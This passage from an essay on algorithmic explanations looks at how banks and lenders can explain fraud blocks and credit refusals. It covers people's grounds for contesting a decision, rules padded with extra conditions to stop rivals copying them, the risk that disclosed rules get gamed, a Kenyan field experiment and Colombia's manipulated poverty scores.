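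They reach the same conclusion about Anchors, which searches for a rule around one case. A customer may believe that a payment she confirmed in the bank's app should always go through, and then see a rule that blocks such payments. If she is right and did confirm the payment, that is enough to show that the block was wrong, so she didn't need the rule.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that work better. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models in equally justified ways, and 70 of them would block the payment while 30 would allow it. Whichever decision is correct under the bank's policy, at least 30 models get it wrong. If the bank picked its model at random from these, the chance of a wrong decision is at least

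min(0.70, 0.30) = 30 percent

The calculation assumes that the recorded data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. The minimum can never exceed 50 percent, so it can't show that the block was probably wrong. But it meets Huang and Grote's lower standard for contesting a decision, which is a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review.

The customer has stronger evidence against the block if she can prove that the bank used wrong data, such as an incorrect record of her device, and the model would have allowed the payment with the right data. The bank can then hardly defend the block without doubting its own model. To make this case, she needs to see the data and test corrected values in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence.

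The most direct evidence comes from outside the model's features. A student accused of cheating can produce her drafts, and the camera buyer can produce the receipt for her phone. A genuine cardholder also knows whether she made a blocked payment, whereas nobody knows, when a lender refuses a loan, whether the applicant would have repaid it. A thief can also claim to have made the payment, so the bank has to verify who is answering. Once it has, it can ask her whether she made the payment, in a text message like Nationwide's, and lift a mistaken block without explaining the rule.

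## How much of a rule can be shown without helping fraud or copying

A bank can ask a customer whether she made a payment without revealing anything about its rules, but showing her a rule creates two risks. People who know the rule may change their behaviour to avoid it, and rivals may collect enough explanations to rebuild the model. Short, exact rules carry the most risk of both kinds because they are easy to understand and can be copied word for word. The two risks need different remedies, because a rival needs many explanations to rebuild the whole model, while a fraudster needs to find only one way past it.

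### Adding conditions to protect the model

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) deals with copying. A lender that follows Rudin's advice to use readable rules reveals the outcome for a whole group of applicants each time it explains a refusal. The researchers fear that such lenders will go back to black boxes with unfaithful explanations. They want models that give people true reasons but can't easily be reconstructed by outsiders.

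Write r for the conditions of a rule that applied to the applicant and e for the conditions in the explanation. By their definition, the explanation is faithful if

r ⊆ e

The message to an applicant must contain every condition of a rule that applied, and it may also contain other conditions that are true of the applicant. In one example, a lender refuses anyone with "income below 5K" and tells a young applicant "income below 5K and age 20 or under". Everyone who meets both conditions is refused, but a rival who reads the message doesn't learn that the lender also refuses older people with that income.

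The lender sets a maximum number of extra conditions, and a program searches for those that leave the fewest past applicants matching the explanation. Suppose 200 past applicants earned less than 5K. Of these, 60 were aged 20 or under, 90 had low savings and 120 rented their homes. If the new applicant meets all three conditions, the quick version of the program first adds age, which excludes the most people. If 50 of the remaining 60 had low savings but only 25 rented, it adds renting next, so the explanation now matches 25 people instead of 200.

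This quick version always excludes at least 63 percent as many people as the best possible choice would, and it usually runs in under a tenth of a second. A slower version finds the best choice. If an explanation the lender has already given also fits a new applicant, the lender repeats it and reveals nothing new.

### How well the added conditions worked

Zhong and colleagues trained a rule set on each of three public credit datasets and simulated attackers who tried to copy the rules. Each attacker sent 2,000 invented applications, received a decision on each and an explanation for each refusal, and trained a model on the results. One attacker chose applications at random outside the groups already explained. Another used a method that picks the most informative cases. The third changed one feature so that it fell just past a limit given in an earlier explanation, such as an income of 5,001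 where the limit was 5,000.

For all three attackers and all three datasets, the chosen conditions revealed fewer of the refused cases than either the exact rule or the exact rule with random extra conditions. On the two larger datasets, the attackers' copies also usually matched the lender's model less closely, and sometimes no better than if the lender had explained nothing. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset, which had 480 loan applications.

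The researchers could test the feature-weighting method LIME only against the attacker who changed one feature at a time. In some of those tests, their own method protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 applications and slightly worse after that. But LIME's explanations were often wrong. When used to predict refusals, these explanations wrongly flagged 19.78 percent of the accepted applicants in the FICO credit data, 15.71 percent in the German credit data and 3.33 percent in the loan data, while the researchers' method wrongly flagged none.

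That zero follows from the definition, because if a lender refuses everyone with an income below 5K, it also refuses any smaller group of them, whatever conditions define the group. The test therefore catches explanations that are too broad but can't detect an added condition that had no effect on the decision.

### Whether the message is still faithful

In the lender's example, age had no effect, because a 40-year-old with the same income would also be refused. The minimal sufficient reason is therefore the income alone. But the applicant may reasonably think her age counted against her and apply again when she turns 21.

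The camera buyer's bank also showed her a redundant condition, the one on the amount, but only because of the order of the tests in its decision tree. A lender using this method would add such a condition on purpose and could still call the message faithful.

Zhong and colleagues defend the definition by pointing out that the lender could split its rule in two:

- income below 5K and age 20 or under: refuse
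- income below 5K and age over 20: refuse

The new model makes exactly the same decisions, and the young applicant's message is now one of its complete rules. They argue that if the message is a faithful explanation when it comes from the new model, it is also faithful when it comes from the original.

The defence is logically sound, but it would justify almost any addition to a rule. A lender could split its rule by star sign and tell an applicant that it refused her because of her low income and her star sign. Checking that an explanation quotes a rule from the model is a weak test of faithfulness, because the same decisions can be written as many different rules. McTavish and colleagues, who also include Rudin, treated this as a fault and simplified equivalent trees to the same rules.

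The researchers would also add a notice that the refusal may have other reasons. The notice would warn the young applicant that turning 21 might not be enough, but she still wouldn't know that her age was irrelevant. They accept that their method doesn't tell people how to get a different decision, because that would reveal which features the model uses. Hiding those features is hard to reconcile with the American requirement that lenders name factors they actually considered.

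The message is still better than a surrogate rule that names only the wrong features. It always includes the real condition, so an applicant who checks every item will check the one that mattered, though she can't tell which one that was.

### How people respond to a known rule

Adding extra conditions to the rule shown offers little protection against fraud. A thief who reads "new device and amount over 500" may waste an attempt by changing the wrong thing, but the bank can't mislead the thief this way without also misleading an honest customer who is buying a camera.

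Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to measure. If an algorithm estimates health from a fitness tracker, a user games it by putting the tracker on a dog, but not by taking up exercise. They don't use the word as a criticism, and it covers the camera buyer who goes back to her old phone, because she was already honest and only the estimate changes. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, count such behaviour as useful if it corrects the algorithm's mistake. The harm comes from people who get a better decision than they should.

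*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game between Jury, who publishes a rule, and Contestant, who can then change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he makes a change if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

One example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, which parents can buy. Suppose the school wants to admit children whose homes originally had at least 100 books, a place is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs 0.04 on the same scale. A family will buy up to 49 books, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school publishes a limit of 100, families that started with as few as 51 books get in. If it publishes a limit of 149, only those that started with at least 100 do. The school then makes the right decisions even though everyone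 knows the rule, but families that started with 100 to 148 books have to buy more to get a place they already deserved.

This works less well for payments. A bank that expects thieves to stay under its limit could lower the limit, but the camera buyer can't lower the camera's price to match. The theory also assumes that people respond perfectly, and *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that the theory's stable solutions depend on everyone doing so.

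Hardt and colleagues note that even secret rules leak and that outsiders can often learn about them from the decisions alone. Cofone and Strandburg think companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure, partly because a complex model is hard to game even for someone who knows how it works. Changing its output may require changing many features together. That argument doesn't apply to a rule with two conditions if the rule actually determines the decisions. If the rule is instead a poor approximation of a complex model, following it may not help a thief and won't help an honest customer.

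Bambauer and Zarsky describe how companies can respond to gaming by using more features, adding randomness or changing the model often. Each response makes a short displayed rule less reliable for predicting the next decision.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested what happens when people see the rule. They built a phone app like those Kenyan lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone use. In one task, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. Some participants knew only this. Others also saw the rule, which had three features, and a calculator that showed how changes in their behaviour would affect their payment.

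An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives the average changes in weekly behaviour.

| Behaviour | Reward for each one (US cents) | Change with rule hidden | Change with rule shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 | −6.6 | +11.8 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | +14.4 | −15.7 |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 | +12.0 | −11.9 |

The rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. People who saw the rule did both, while people who had to guess it did the opposite. But responses varied so much that none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

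Across several tasks, disclosure reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 17 percent on average, but by only 6 percent for rules designed to withstand manipulation. To design these rules, the researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time and measured how easily they did it. People found texts easier to change than calls, so the new income rule put much less weight on outgoing texts.

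Disclosure therefore weakened the rules somewhat but didn't make them useless. The figures don't apply directly to payment fraud, because the researchers offered ordinary people small sums to influence the result. Thieves have more to gain and can practise, and a bank can't pay them to reveal which features they find easy to change.

### Who should see what

A reviewer needs the exact rule, including any earlier rules in a list, to work out whether a block would still stand once a mistake in the data is corrected. But employees could misuse or leak the rule. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) describes what happened when officials in Colombia learned the formula for a poverty score. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and local governments ran the interviews that determined the score.

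After local officials received the formula in 1997, the distribution of scores developed a sharp jump exactly at 47. There was no such jump in household surveys that had no effect on benefits. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people had falsified the answers rather than the final score. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were close, and it appeared to be smaller where local monitoring was stronger.

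Fraud reviewers don't win votes by releasing payments, so they usually have less reason to cheat. But the Colombian case shows that showing a rule only to insiders doesn't make it safe. A bank should record who looks up its rules and watch for payments that cluster just under a limit.

**Customers.** A bank can tell a customer part of its rule without misleading her. It could name only conditions that mattered and tell her that it has left others out. It could also announce several possible rules, one of which is the real one, an approach studied in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). For example, the bank could say that its limit for new devices is 300, 500 or 700, which is true but doesn't reveal the exact limit. However, the paper proves that choosing the best set of rules to announce can be computationally hard.

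Which conditions to reveal should depend on who can meet them. Cofone and Strandburg explain that a signal is informative if it is easy to send for people who have the desired quality and hard for everyone else. Confirming a payment in the bank's app is easy for the real cardholder and should be hard for a thief, so the bank can tell the camera buyer to do it. Keeping a payment under 500 is easier for a thief who can choose what to buy than for someone who wants a particular camera, so the bank has more reason to withhold the limit.

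A lender can often safely disclose the features in its rule that applicants can't change. Cofone and Strandburg give an example from hiring, in which an employer prefers tall people for stocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't become taller, but she can argue that height matters less than the employer thinks.

The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes giving regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes from showing its criteria to the people subject to its decisions. Only the second lets those people adapt to the rule. An auditor with full access could remove redundant conditions from the bank's messages and check that the remaining ones affected the decisions. The auditor could also test whether the bank needs to keep a limit secret. Cofone and Strandburg warn that companies have their own interests in secrecy,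 so their claims that they need it shouldn't be accepted without checking.

An audit doesn't replace the message to the customer. The auditor can confirm that the bank treats a phone as new for its first month, but it's the camera buyer who would notice that the bank has the wrong date for her phone.
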